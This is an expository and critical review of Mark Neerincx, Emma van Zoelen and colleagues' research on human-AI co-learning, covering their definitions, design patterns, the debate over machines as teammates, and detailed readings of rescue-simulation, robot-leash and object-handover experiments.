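# Mark Neerincx on human-AI co-learning and mutual adaptation

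## What Neerincx and his colleagues mean by co-learning

In human-AI co-learning, a person and a machine work on the same task, each changes its behaviour in response to the other, and the pair keep the changes that worked. Co-learning research lets both sides change at once, but Emma van Zoelen observes in her 2025 doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, that most research lets only one change. Either the machine learns while the researchers treat the person's strategy as fixed, or the person learns to handle a machine and the researchers pay little attention to what the machine does in return.

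Mark Neerincx supervised that thesis. He is principal scientist at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, and professor of human-centred computing at Delft University of Technology. On TNO's page *Mark Neerincx*, he describes his aim as AI that supports "lifelong human-agent co-learning", so that people and machines form one mutually adapting group with hybrid intelligence. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (2020), which Neerincx wrote with Akata, Grossi, Hindriks and many others, defines hybrid intelligence as human and machine intelligence combined to extend what people can do instead of replacing them, and to reach goals that neither could reach alone.

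Neerincx continued this work in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), written with Ruben Verhagen and others, which covers the field's definitions and challenges. He also supervised Verhagen's thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, which Verhagen defended in April 2026. Most of the work on co-learning itself is joint, though, and the lead author is usually van Zoelen or Karel van den Bosch of TNO.

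### The six challenges of 2019

*Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019), with Neerincx as fourth author, is an early statement of the programme. Its argument is based on an imaginary disaster team, whose leader directs two groups, one with a drone and one with a ground robot, towards a valley where there may be victims and toxic gas. Every person and machine has an "ePartner", a software assistant that keeps a model of its user and of the rest of the team.

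The drone's group finds the planned road blocked, so the ground robot takes another route and its ePartner explains why. Later the drone's operator gets so absorbed in inconclusive data that she overlooks the battery and an approaching storm. Her ePartner detects this, points both out to her and alerts the leader. Afterwards the whole team reviews the episode, and she picks training scenarios to practise.

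For any of this to work, van den Bosch and colleagues argue, the machines would have to meet six challenges:

1. A shared vocabulary. The machine must be able to turn what it has picked up as statistical associations into concepts that its partners also use, because otherwise it has nothing to communicate with.
2. Shared work agreements. It must have access to the team's rules about who does what and who needs to hear about what (in the example, one group alerts the other to new obstacles), and it must be able to revise them as the team learns.
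3. A model of the task. It must learn which actions lead to which outcomes under which conditions, and extend that knowledge with experience.
4. A model of itself. It must represent its own goals, capabilities, resources and plans, down to the state of its battery.
5. A model of its partners, which psychologists call a theory of mind. It must infer from behaviour what a partner wants, believes and can manage at the moment, predict what the partner will do next, and correct the model when the prediction fails.
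6. Communication. It must be able to explain its actions in terms that suit the listener, both on request and unprompted when it expects the listener to be puzzled.

Van den Bosch and colleagues drew this demanding list from the literature on human teams and human-machine interaction, without an experiment of their own. Krause, Paulheim and colleagues (2024), in *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs*, use the six as a checklist of models for factory systems and add a seventh, for laws and ethical norms. They also cite a finding that is a good argument for co-learning. An update that improves an AI system at its own job can make the whole team perform worse, presumably because the person had adjusted to the old system and that adjustment no longer fits the new one.

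A member of the group has since questioned the fifth challenge. A Dutch doctoral thesis comes with a list of propositions for the candidate to defend, and one of van Zoelen's is that an AI system can adapt properly to a human partner without any formal model of that partner. (Neerincx approved the propositions as defendable, which does not mean he agrees with them.) The two positions are compatible if the 2019 list describes everything full co-learning requires, including explanations, and the proposition covers only adaptation. A robot that learns from experience which actions work will adapt to its partner's habits even without such a model, because those habits affect which actions work, but it still could not explain its actions to anyone.

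### Co-adaptation, co-learning and co-evolution

By 2021, researchers were using "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" interchangeably, and a few also used "co-evolution". In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) examined how experimenters used the three terms and proposed distinguishing them by how long the process takes, whether the new behaviour lasts, and whether anyone is trying to learn.

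| | Co-adaptation | Co-learning | Co-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timespan | Seconds to hours | Hours to weeks | Weeks to years |
| Persistence | New behaviour need not last, and probably does not carry over to other contexts | New behaviour lasts, and possibly carries over to other contexts | New behaviour may last for a while but may also keep changing |
| Intention | A by-product of interacting, with an implicit or explicit drive to do better | Learning is an explicit goal | A by-product of interacting, possibly with an implicit drive to do better |

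In the same paper, they also define co-learning as two alternating stages. In the first, co-adaptation, the partners watch each other and adjust, often without noticing. In the second, the partners communicate about the adjustments and give each other feedback, and so become aware of what they have learned. According to Neerincx and his colleagues, the second stage makes the behaviour last, because a habit that nobody has noticed is easy to lose when the situation changes.

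They illustrate co-learning with a storyboard in which a person and a robot clear rocks off an earthquake victim. The robot lifts a large rock without understanding that this will send a smaller one down towards the victim's head. The person sees it coming and stops the smaller rock. The person can now learn that the robot does not understand how rocks fall, and the robot can learn that lifting that rock was a mistake. So far this is co-adaptation, and it may go no further. The person may just stay near the pile from then on, ready to catch falling rocks. It becomes co-learning when the two communicate about what happened and plan how to handle such a pile together in future.

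The definitions by timespan and by stages can conflict. A pair that clears rocks for ten minutes and then agrees on a rule has gone through both stages, but in far less time than the hours to weeks in the table. In the opening chapter of her thesis, van Zoelen defines co-learning without a timespan, as a process in which human and machine adapt at the same time while collaborating, and can eventually consolidate, share and sustain the adaptations that succeed. Her definition seems more useful, since what matters in practice is whether the behaviour lasts. Either way, a short laboratory session in which nobody discusses what the team has learned is a study of co-adaptation only, which is how van Zoelen and her co-authors described their 2021 rescue experiment.

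### From communication to a shared mental model

The thesis also changes the second stage, which Van Zoelen now calls "shared mental model updating". A shared mental model is the partners' common understanding of the task and of how the team works. Research on human teams links the habit of updating it together to lasting adaptation. The partners update the model with collaboration patterns, Van Zoelen's term for recurring ways of working together that emerge between partners (called "interaction patterns" in the 2021 papers). The partner that recognises a pattern describes it in a fixed form and stores it in the team's model, so that both can use it in similar situations. After the near miss with the rock, the stored pattern might be that the person holds loose stones in place whenever the robot lifts something from underneath them.

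The partners still do this by communicating, but their communication now has to produce a lasting description of the pattern, which matters more for the machine than for the person. Two human rescuers can agree on what to do with a gesture and a few words because they share so much background. A robot lacks that background, so it needs the pattern in a form that it can match to a situation and carry out. This is the need for a shared vocabulary, the first of the 2019 challenges, and one of van Zoelen's propositions is that co-learning cannot succeed without a common, grounded representation of the collaborative behaviour.

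### Terms from the experiments

To study co-learning, researchers need tasks that give the partners a reason to adapt. They design these tasks around interdependence, which can be hard or soft. In a hard dependency, the partners need each other to finish the task. For example, the person needs the robot if a large rock blocks the way and only the robot can lift it. In a soft dependency, one partner can help the other do better, as when the person foresees a rockfall. Van Zoelen applies the idea in both directions, so the machine sometimes has to rely on the person too.

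They also need a machine that adapts. One option is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards which action to choose in each situation. Van Zoelen and colleagues chose it for the rescue task because the human partner keeps changing, so nobody could work out the best behaviour beforehand, and because the task takes a sequence of actions, each of which alters the pile. The other option is a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden operator controls a robot that participants believe to be acting by itself. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (2022), by Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen, Neerincx and colleagues, reports one in a search-and-rescue task. Such a study can show how people respond to an adaptive partner, but not that a machine can learn to be one.

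Van Zoelen judges how well a collaboration went by task measures, such as completion time, and by collaboration fluency, a questionnaire measure of how smoothly participants felt the joint work went.

### Team design patterns

Collaboration patterns arise between partners during the work, whereas designers write team design patterns beforehand. A team design pattern describes a way to divide work between people and machines, and is general enough to reuse in another field. In *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues, including Neerincx (2023), derived three team design patterns from a workshop in Amsterdam in June 2022. Four groups of about six people each worked through one case: firefighting with robots, assembly and repair, wildlife monitoring, and emotional support for children.

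In the first pattern, the AI recommends options and the person decides. In the second, the AI does the work and calls for a person when it reaches its limits, for example when a ground robot finds a conscious victim in a burning factory. In the third, the AI does the work and a person checks the result. This third pattern fitted all four cases. The evidence for the patterns is thin so far, because few practitioners took part and van Zoelen and colleagues had not tried any of the three in a working system.

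In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) use a standard template to describe a proposed pattern for co-adaptation itself. They recommend it when partners have to collaborate, do not know the best strategy, and face a task with many aspects that are hard to put into words or agreements. They expect it to reduce idle time and mistakes and to improve mutual understanding. However, adapting takes time, which may hurt performance at first, and partners make mistakes while they are still finding out what works.

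In their worked example, a person and a robot arm assemble a product. The robot holds up a heavy part so that the person can adjust it from below, but the person hesitates, afraid of being crushed. The robot turns the part upside down to make it easier to reach, the person changes their way of working to suit, and trust grows. The person may then trust the robot too much and climb on top of the part, believing it will bear their weight, when the robot cannot hold them. Van Zoelen and colleagues attribute this to adapting too quickly or without enough thought. The same process builds both warranted and excessive trust, and the template contains no test for telling them apart.

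### Is a machine a teammate?

All of this assumes that a machine can be a partner, which Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson dispute in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaboration requires parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, and that current AI systems do not qualify. They propose calling the relationship heteronomy instead. The machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues an end, but a human always chose that end, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. An AI "co-worker" will usually belong to the employer, and calling it a teammate makes it harder to see that it is an extension of capital and not of labour.

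In her thesis, Van Zoelen addresses a narrower form of the objection, that the team view is needless anthropomorphism that leaves people less in control or lets them evade responsibility. She replies that the view has opened up subjects worth studying, such as how partners swap roles, how they share autonomy and how a person's trust in a machine comes to match the machine's trustworthiness. People respond socially to machines anyway, so those responses should be studied.

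She also gives a practical reason. She is interested in cases where the machine is better at some part of the job, but the person cannot easily tell which part and the machine may have no reliable estimate of its own strengths. A person who explores this together with the machine is less likely to overuse or underuse it.

This is a good defence of a research method, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. Researchers can study role swapping and trust without holding that the machine is a peer, and the defence doesn't address the argument about who owns the machine. The rescue task even fits the description of heteronomy quite well, since the researchers set the goal and the robot could choose only how to reach it.

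The two sides are closer on anthropomorphism than the dispute suggests. Neerincx's profile emphasises that machines process information and make decisions in fundamentally different ways from people, and one of van Zoelen's propositions is that designers should not make AI partners mimic human behaviour. She disagrees with the critics about control. In another proposition, she argues that people like to control machines as tools, and that a machine can be a true team partner only if people accept that it is better than they are at certain things. Her participants were not always willing to accept this. When they were given a way to share patterns with the machine, they tended to use it to direct the machine. Van Zoelen thought this broke the co-adaptive dynamic, but someone persuaded by Evans, Robbins and Bryson could take it as a sign that the participants had understood the relationship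 correctly.

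## The 2021 rescue simulation: a person and a learning robot

In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen and colleagues turned the storyboard about the earthquake victim into a simple computer game that a person plays with a learning robot. They wanted to see how each partner changes when both can change, and whether the person's changes affect what the robot learns. They deliberately limited the study to co-adaptation. In *Human-robot Co-learning for fluent collaborations*, van Zoelen, Bosch and Neerincx (2021) planned to start with implicit adaptation and add communication and a model of the human partner later.

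### The task and the participants

On the screen, a victim lies under a pile of rocks, with the participant's character on the left and the robot on the right. The team has to remove every rock on top of the victim and clear a path from one side. They should work quickly and let as few rocks as possible fall on the victim.

The robot can lift rocks of any size and break large ones into pieces. The participant can lift only small rocks but, unlike the robot, can foresee what will fall when a rock moves.

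Each participant played an easy level five times and then a harder one three times. The team can solve the easy level just by clearing away all the rocks, though breaking rocks can easily hurt the victim. The harder level contains a brown rock that neither partner can pick up. If it lands on the victim, the team can no longer finish.

Van Zoelen and colleagues recruited 24 people through LinkedIn, the university, an online community on AI and design, and the interns at TNO. Their average age was 24.8, all had a university degree in science or engineering, and most had little or no experience working with robots. They played from home over a video call. In the description of her dataset, *Mutual Adaptation for Human-Robot Co-Learning*, van Zoelen (2021) adds that the participants received only limited information about how the robot behaved, so they had to work it out by watching.

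The researchers dropped two participants because of connection and data problems. They also lost one other person's questionnaire answers and another's robot log, which left 21 people for each of those analyses. One group thought aloud while playing and the other stayed silent, because thinking aloud can affect how people learn.

### How the robot learned

A robot that has only eight short runs to learn in needs a very small problem. Van Zoelen and colleagues therefore divided the task into four working phases and a goal phase:

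- Phase 1 lasts from the start until the piles, added together, are 10 rocks lower.
- Phase 2 lasts until they are 20 rocks lower.
- Phase 3 lasts until either nothing lies on top of the victim or one side is clear.
- Phase 4 lasts until both are true, which is the goal phase and ends the run.

In each working phase, the robot chooses one of three preset strategies: picking up all rocks, taking a more passive role that focuses on large rocks, or breaking rocks. Fixed rules determine what it does within a strategy, so it learns only which strategy to use in which phase.

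It learns this by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The robot keeps a table with a number, called a Q-value, for every strategy in every phase, which makes 12 numbers here. Each one estimates the total reward still to come if the robot uses that strategy now and chooses well afterwards. When the team moves on to another phase, the robot receives a reward and corrects the number for the strategy it has just used. The standard rule is

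$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \bigl( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \bigr)$$

where $s$ is the phase, $a$ the strategy, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next phase. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The reward depended on how long the phase took and how much extra harm the victim suffered. The robot also received one if the run ended because time ran out or the task became unsolvable.

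The robot was greedy, meaning that it always chose the strategy with the highest Q-value. As the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* explains, a learner that always does what currently looks best may never discover a better option. Van Zoelen and colleagues avoided this problem by setting all the Q-values to 0 at the start and making every total reward negative, so any strategy the robot had tried had a lower Q-value than any it had not tried.

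The invented numbers below illustrate this for phase 1, using a learning rate of one half. In the first three runs, the next phase still has an untried strategy with a value of 0, so that phase adds nothing to the sum.

| Run | Pick up all | Large rocks | Breaking | Robot chooses | Reward | New value of that strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pick up all | −6 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Large rocks | −10 | −5 |
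| 3 | −3 | −5 | 0 | Breaking | −8 | −4 |
| 4 | −3 | −5 | −4 | Pick up all | | |

Run 4 is the first in which the robot chooses based on what it has learned, and its estimates are still rough. If picking up all rocks earns −6 again in run 4, as it did in run 1, its value falls to −4.5, before counting anything from later phases. That is below the −4 for breaking, so the robot would switch to breaking in run 5 although nothing had gone wrong. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* warns that optimistic starting values make a learner explore but can leave its estimates wrong for a long time.

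The real robot had little time to correct them. There are 81 ways to assign three strategies to four phases, and the robot received only about one reward per phase in each run if the team went through the phases in order. By the end of the easy level, it had roughly five rewards for each phase, three of them from when it was forced to try out strategies.

The table also contains nothing about the person. A phase is defined entirely by where the rocks are, so the robot could adapt to its partner only through the partner's effect on speed and harm. Van Zoelen later cited this study to support her proposition that adapting to a partner does not require a formal model of them.

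### Twenty-three patterns

Van Zoelen and colleagues labelled the teams' behaviour in the screen captures and their own notes, used the interviews and the thinking aloud to understand the reasons for it, and then grouped the labels into 52 behaviours. They removed those unrelated to adaptation, such as picking up the top rocks, and those that were judgements of how well someone was doing instead of descriptions of what they did, which left 38.

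They sorted these 38 into 9 stable situations and 29 sudden adaptations, two categories from their study of people leading a robot on a leash. Finally, they merged similar behaviours and reworded them to apply outside the rescue task. This produced 23 collaboration patterns, 5 of them stable situations and 18 sudden adaptations.

In one stable situation, damage control, the person concentrates on preventing harm the robot would otherwise cause. In another, the person alternates between working and waiting for the robot. The sudden adaptations vary more. Some participants tried to communicate by doing the kind of action they wanted the robot to do. Others avoided the robot so that it would not treat their movements as a signal. The patterns also include doing something useless or harmful because there is nothing else to do.

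Van Zoelen and colleagues offer the list as a vocabulary for describing similar teams, but say that it is incomplete and depends on the task. The definitions of all five stable situations have the human as their subject, although the aim was to study both partners equally. Several "sudden adaptations", such as feeling alone or being pleasantly surprised, are feelings that might lead someone to adapt rather than changes in behaviour. The researchers partly deal with this by separating the triggers of an adaptation from its outcomes.

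In her thesis, van Zoelen draws on this study and the two with physical robots to propose that co-adaptation consists of stable strategies with sudden shifts between them, rather than gradual change. The rescue data fit this, since some participants changed their approach radically between runs or even within one. But part of the suddenness came from the study's design. The robot had to change strategy after the first run and again after the second, and the level changed in run 6. A participant who responded to any of these changes would appear to adapt suddenly.

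### How the collaboration felt

After every run, participants answered three questions about collaboration fluency and rated their confidence in their strategy from 1 to 10. The two measures rose and fell together. Fluency began fairly high, dropped in runs 2 and 3, recovered in runs 4 and 5, dropped again when the harder level began in run 6, and then rose.

The differences between runs were significant overall (F = 5.97, p < 0.0001). Thinking aloud had no detectable effect. Participants who did it gave an average score of 40.56, and those who stayed silent gave 45.12 (p = 0.38).

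Van Zoelen and colleagues think the early scores probably came about because the robot had to try each of its three strategies in the first three runs. In run 1 it picked up all rocks, which is the easiest strategy for a person to work with. In runs 2 and 3 it used the other two, which are hard to understand from the outside. From run 4 it could choose, and it mostly went back to picking up all rocks. Participants had also had more practice with it by then.

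They conclude that the design allowed the team to learn. That may well be true, but the early scores are weak evidence for it, because people would have given much the same scores if they had learned nothing and disliked two of the three strategies. The harder level is a better test, since by then the robot had finished its compulsory round of the strategies. Fluency rose there, but the difference between run 6 and run 8 was not significant (p = 0.114).

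Van Zoelen and colleagues relied on questionnaires because performance was hard to compare between teams that worked so differently and sometimes made the task unsolvable. The robot's rewards reflected speed and harm to the victim, but the researchers looked at its Q-values instead because they cared more about what it learned to do than how well it scored. So they do not report whether the teams got faster or hurt the victim less.

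### What the robot learned with different people

Across all participants, the robot's preferences varied with the level. After trying every strategy, it came to prefer picking up all rocks in the easy level, as that level's design would suggest. In the harder level, it chose the other two strategies more often. Its preferences barely differed between the later phases.

More participants adapted to the robot in later runs, but the increase was not steady, and they did not all end up with the same approach. Van Zoelen and colleagues therefore grouped participants by how they had adapted over the whole session rather than in individual runs.

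| Participants | What they did | What their robots came to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 did not adapt | Worked on their own task, or kept switching approach because they focused too much on the robot | Picking up all rocks in the easy level and other strategies in the harder one, but only weakly |
| 6 balanced waiting and acting | Held back so that the robot would act, then responded to what it did | The same, more clearly |
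| 7 actively used the robot's strategies | Waited on top of a rock to get the robot to lift or break it | Large rocks and breaking already in the easy level, with a slight return to picking up all rocks near the end |

People in the third group had worked out that their own position influenced the robot, and they used this to steer it. Their robots then learned to rely more on the strategies that the steering made useful. Van Zoelen and colleagues describe this as team-level learning and say the results suggest that more adaptation by the participant improved the robot's learning.

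That claim calls for caution because the groups are small and van Zoelen and colleagues did not test the differences between them statistically. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate what a robot learned because of the task from what it learned because of a particular person. They would need a baseline for that, and suggest pairing the robot with a simulated human that follows fixed rules. They rule out letting the robot work alone because a team task requires both partners. That seems too strict for at least the easy level, where this robot could lift every rock.

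The way the groups were formed is also a problem. The third group consists of people who actively used the large-rock and breaking strategies, and the finding is that their robots learned those same strategies. Some overlap is built in, because people can't take advantage of a robot's rock-breaking unless the robot is breaking rocks. The robots could also have influenced the people. If a robot happened to settle on breaking early, for instance because of a lucky reward in run 3, its partner had more chances to notice and exploit this, making the partner more likely to end up in the third group.

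Comparing the other two groups mostly avoids this problem, because waiting and acting can both be part of any strategy. But those two groups differed only in degree.

Even if the influence is real, it isn't clear that it helped. Van Zoelen and colleagues cite the shift from picking up all rocks in the easy level to other strategies in the harder one as evidence that the robot could learn what works best. By that standard, the robots of the six people who balanced waiting and acting learned best. The robots in the third group went against the trend, breaking rocks in the level where this most easily hurt the victim. Their partners' guidance may have made this safe, but only a comparison of speed and harm could show that.

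Van Zoelen, in describing the dataset, suggests only that how much people adapted influenced which strategies the robot chose. The evidence supports this weaker claim better.

This also matters for her proposition about partner models. The robot adapted to the levels without any model of its partner, but these data leave it uncertain whether the robot also adapted to the individual partner.

### Five expectations, and the case against convergence

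Before the experiment, van Zoelen and colleagues listed five things they expected to observe if their game was suitable for studying co-adaptation. Afterwards, they judged that one expectation had held, three had partly held and one had not held.

They found that different participants developed different ways of doing the task. They found only partial support for the idea that the robot would learn different things with different people, since the robots' tables had much in common. Support was also partial for the ideas that different teams would converge on different ways of working and that each person would settle on a strategy. People became steadier, but eight runs were not enough to show that anyone had settled. They had also expected the robot to converge on a particular sequence of strategies with most participants, but it did not.

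Three of the five expectations were about convergence, and none of the three fully held. Van Zoelen and colleagues responded by questioning convergence as a criterion. Researchers usually want a reinforcement learner to converge because they assume there is a best solution to find, but a changing task may not have one. Unexpected events can make a good strategy useless, as the brown rock did here, and a partner that has permanently settled on one strategy is then worse to work with.

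They propose judging co-learning by whether successful patterns emerge and last. The machine would learn short sequences of interaction that have worked several times and store them as rules, rather than search for one best policy. It could then apply these rules in similar situations, combine them, and revise them when they stopped working. On this view, the team still needs stability in the individual patterns, but not in its behaviour as a whole.

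This argument makes sense for disaster work, where conditions keep changing, but it explains the experiment's results less convincingly. The easy level stayed the same for five runs, so a robot that failed to settle there was not responding to a change in the task, although it may have been responding to a change in its partner. A simpler explanation is that the robot had only two runs left in that level after trying everything once. In these data, a robot that stays flexible would look the same as one that has not learned much yet.

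The new criterion is also demanding, and the teams might not have met it either. Van Zoelen writes in her thesis that people and machines in these studies often drifted away from a pattern that had emerged, and that some teams performed poorly as a result. She suspects this was partly because they could not talk about the patterns. The 2021 experiment could not show whether a pattern lasts, because no team went back to the easy level after playing the harder one. A ninth run on the easy level would have been a simple way to test whether the partners still had a pattern they could reuse.

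## Studies with physical robots: the leash and the handover

In the rescue game, participants could influence the robot only by moving their character and the rocks. With a robot in the same room, people can also pull, hesitate or let go, often without noticing. Van Zoelen and colleagues wanted to study these adjustments and took human-animal pairs as their model. A blind person and a guide dog, for example, have to work out through touch and movement when the person should follow or give directions.

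### A robot on a leash

In the leash study, 18 students at Eindhoven University of Technology each crossed a field four times while holding a robot's leash. The robot had no humanlike features and was heavy enough to pull a person along. The student and robot could communicate directly only through the leash.

The experiment predates Neerincx's involvement. Van Zoelen and colleagues note that it was partly van Zoelen's master's project, and its first results appeared in a conference paper by van Zoelen, Barakova and Rauterberg (2020), *Adaptive Leader-Follower Behavior in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Neerincx and van den Bosch supervised a new analysis of the same data, which van Zoelen published with them in 2021.

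Each team started with 60 points, lost one point every second until it reached the other side, and gained 10 for every hidden virtual object it picked up. A detour to an object therefore raised the final score if it took less than ten seconds. Only the robot had the objects' locations, and only the person could judge the route and the distance to the goal.

Suppose walking straight across takes 20 seconds and scores 40. Letting the robot collect three objects in 50 seconds also scores 40. But a person who follows the robot to two objects near the route and then leads it to the goal, all in 30 seconds, scores 50. These times are invented, but the researchers tuned the real scoring so that always leading and always following scored about the same, and a mixture could beat both.

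An operator steered the robot by fixed rules. If the leash was tight, the robot moved towards the person. If it was loose, the robot kept to a planned route. If the team had left that route, the robot headed for the nearest remaining object, or for the goal if no objects remained. Most Wizard-of-Oz studies hide the operator, but because of technical limitations this one stood on the field in plain view. Two people in a pilot had stopped paying attention to the operator after a few seconds, but Van Zoelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew a person was in control and that this may have affected how they behaved.

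The rules were the same in the fourth round as in the first. The robot reacted to the person from moment to moment but learned nothing, so any lasting change was in the person. In her thesis, van Zoelen therefore discusses the study under the heading of human adaptation.

### Leading, following and everything between

The researchers used the videos to code whether each person was leading or following at every moment, judging by the leash, the person's movement and their position relative to the robot. Almost every participant had a unique combination of these. Going by the leash alone, six people mostly led throughout, and another six led at first but followed more as the rounds went on. The second group scored better, but the groups are too small to conclude much.

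Collaboration fluency rose significantly within three rounds. People who led more tended to give lower fluency scores, a weak but significant correlation. Van Zoelen and colleagues take this to mean that people who were less willing to follow the robot also found it less cooperative. But people may also have pulled harder because they found the robot uncooperative.

Fluency rose in this study even though the robot could not learn. So when fluency rises with a learning robot in the other studies, that rise alone is not evidence that the robot's learning contributed.

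The researchers then examined the moments when people switched between leading and following, and what happened between those moments. They found 34 types of interaction.

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable situation | 10 | The person speeds ahead and drags the robot along |
| Sudden adaptation | 17 | Close to the goal, the person pulls the leash and heads for it |
| Gradual adaptation | 5 | The robot gradually leads more |
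| Active negotiation | 2 | The person repeatedly pulls the robot in some direction, waits for it to go and then follows it |

They reworded these as 26 collaboration patterns that could apply to other tasks, and described what people did as sequences of patterns. In the second round, for example, participant 14 was following the robot (a stable situation) when they neared the goal. This prompted the participant to go back and search for more objects (a sudden adaptation), tugging at the leash in short bursts to bring the robot along (an active negotiation). But the robot had already collected everything, so it set off for the goal whenever the leash went slack. Eventually the participant gave in and followed it again.

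The sequence shows how much a person has to guess when a leash is the only means of communication. The participant was asking for something the robot could no longer provide because the objects were gone, and the robot had no way to communicate this.

### Learning to hand over an object

Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning*, replaced the operator with a learning algorithm. Neerincx is again a co-author. They began by drawing five requirements for co-learning with a physical robot from the literature:

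1. Shared goal. The person and the robot receive similar rewards, which depend on how well they do together.
2. Synchrony. The robot can learn at the same pace as the person.
3. Interdependence. The task has hard dependencies and leaves room for soft ones, in both directions.
4. Adaptability. The robot can keep changing its behaviour throughout, because the person may change too.
5. Transparency. Each partner can observe and understand what the other is doing.

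They then designed a task to meet them. A robot arm with a soft hand had to pass an object to a person who was tracking an asteroid on a screen. The person needed the object as a projectile to deflect the asteroid, but had to keep their eyes on the screen and one hand on the mouse, and use the other hand to hold down a button until a bar filled up. The pair then had 20 seconds to complete the handover.

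The screen task gave the person a reason to want the object. It also made the robot harder to watch. Otherwise, the person would have had much more information about the robot than the robot had about them.

Six master's students at Delft each worked with the robot for four sessions of ten minutes, with roughly 20 to 30 attempts per session. For the robot to learn anything in that time, the problem had to be small. The researchers therefore split it into three phases, each with its own table of Q-values:

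- In phase 1, the robot detects whether the person's hand is within reach, and chooses between waiting and moving towards the person.
- In phase 2, it detects which way the person's hand is turned, and chooses between holding the object out with its palm up and turning its palm down to drop the object.
- In phase 3, it detects whether the person is pulling on the object and whether its own hand is still fully closed, and learns when and how far to open that hand.

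Each of these four observations has two possible values. Together they would give 16 situations, but the robot has to distinguish only two in each of the first two phases and four in the last.

A successful handover earned 10 points plus one for every second left, and a failure cost 10 points. The robot also lost a point for each action, which discouraged it from getting stuck in a loop. A pair that succeeded with 12 seconds left after five actions would therefore get 10 + 12 − 5 = 17 points. The person saw the reward as a score. Because the reward came only at the end of an attempt, the algorithm kept a record of the choices made along the way (an "eligibility trace") and used the reward to adjust the values of all of them.

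The robot also never stopped experimenting. It started by choosing at random and did so less often over time, but the share of random choices could not fall below 20%. A handover takes at least three choices, so even at that minimum, about half of all handovers would include a random one. This kept the robot adaptable but made it less predictable for anyone who had settled on a way of working. Van Zoelen and colleagues say the robot experimented less when the team was succeeding and more when it was failing. The formula they print does the opposite, so one of the two must be wrong.

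### Which pairs met the requirements

The researchers judged each pair separately, using videos, interviews, the robot's Q-values and the share of failures that each partner caused. They used these shares to assess synchrony, because if one partner learns faster than the other, its share of the failures should fall.

| Requirement | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
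| Synchrony | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interdependence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Adaptability | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

According to the abstract, three of the six pairs met all five requirements, but in the results only pairs B and F did. The third is presumably pair A, which van Zoelen and colleagues say achieved co-learning even though it lacked a shared goal.

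Participant A tried to train the robot to hand over the object in a particular way, and let an attempt succeed only when the robot let go by itself. The pair's success rate was low, yet A rated fluency fairly high, and both improved over time. Participant D first tried to succeed, then realised before the last session that the robot learned by trial and error. D began failing on purpose to punish behaviour they disliked, and performance dropped.

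The other two pairs fell short less deliberately. Participant C was so absorbed in the screen task that they never understood what the robot was doing, and the pair hardly improved. Pair E was still trying out strategies at the end, and the researchers think it might have met the requirements with more time.

Pairs A and D reveal a gap between the first requirement, which concerns rewards, and the way the researchers assessed it. The design gave the person and the robot the same score in every pair, but a designer can only suggest a goal to a person, even though they can choose the robot's reward. When the researchers assessed the requirement by asking people what they had been trying to do, they found that two of the six had at some point stopped caring about the score.

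The tests for interdependence and adaptability also conflict. The main evidence for interdependence was that a pair settled on one strategy, and the evidence for adaptability was that its preferred strategy changed markedly towards the end. A pair that found a good strategy in the first session and kept to it could not have shown adaptability, even though co-learning is supposed to produce lasting behaviour.

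Most pairs did not get better at the task. Van Zoelen and colleagues argue that co-learning can occur without an immediate gain, and they expect gains in longer studies with more people. That is possible, but the five requirements describe how a pair learned, and there is little evidence so far that meeting them makes a pair more successful. The pairs also had no way to discuss what they had learned, so this was co-adaptation in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. Van Zoelen also describes it that way in her thesis.

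### Sudden shifts and gradual change

Van Zoelen's proposition that co-adaptation consists of stable strategies and sudden shifts excludes gradual change. In the summary of her thesis, she claims only that co-adaptation "usually does not happen gradually".

The cautious version fits the leash study better, since 5 of its 34 types were gradual. But this is a count of types, not occurrences, so it is a poor measure of how common gradual change was. One person slowly coming to trust the robot over four rounds would add one type, however much of that person's behaviour it explained. The method also favoured sudden changes, because the researchers looked for moments when a code switched from leading to following. Even a leash that slackened gradually would switch from "stretched" to "loose" at some point.

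The gradual patterns, which include letting the robot do more over time and learning to predict what it will do, also look most like learning. In the leash paper, van Zoelen and colleagues wrote that gradual adaptations often follow discovering something about the partner, whereas sudden ones often follow an event. In the rescue paper, they used only the stable and sudden categories, and wrote that sudden adaptations often follow such a discovery. The rescue simulation is therefore not independent evidence against gradual change, because its classification had no category for it.

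It is hard to tell from the handover study whether strategies changed gradually or suddenly. Four pairs changed their preferred strategy markedly, but the researchers report strategies per ten-minute session, so a change spread over 25 handovers would look the same as one that happened overnight. Only participant D clearly switched all at once.

All three robots also had only a few distinct behaviours. A robot's Q-values can drift slowly without affecting what it does until one value overtakes another, and the person working with it then has to respond to a sudden change. In the rescue paper, van Zoelen and colleagues suggest giving a future robot behaviour that it can use to a greater or lesser degree, to make statistical analysis easier. Such a robot would also be a good test of the proposition, because it could change gradually if that suited the pair.

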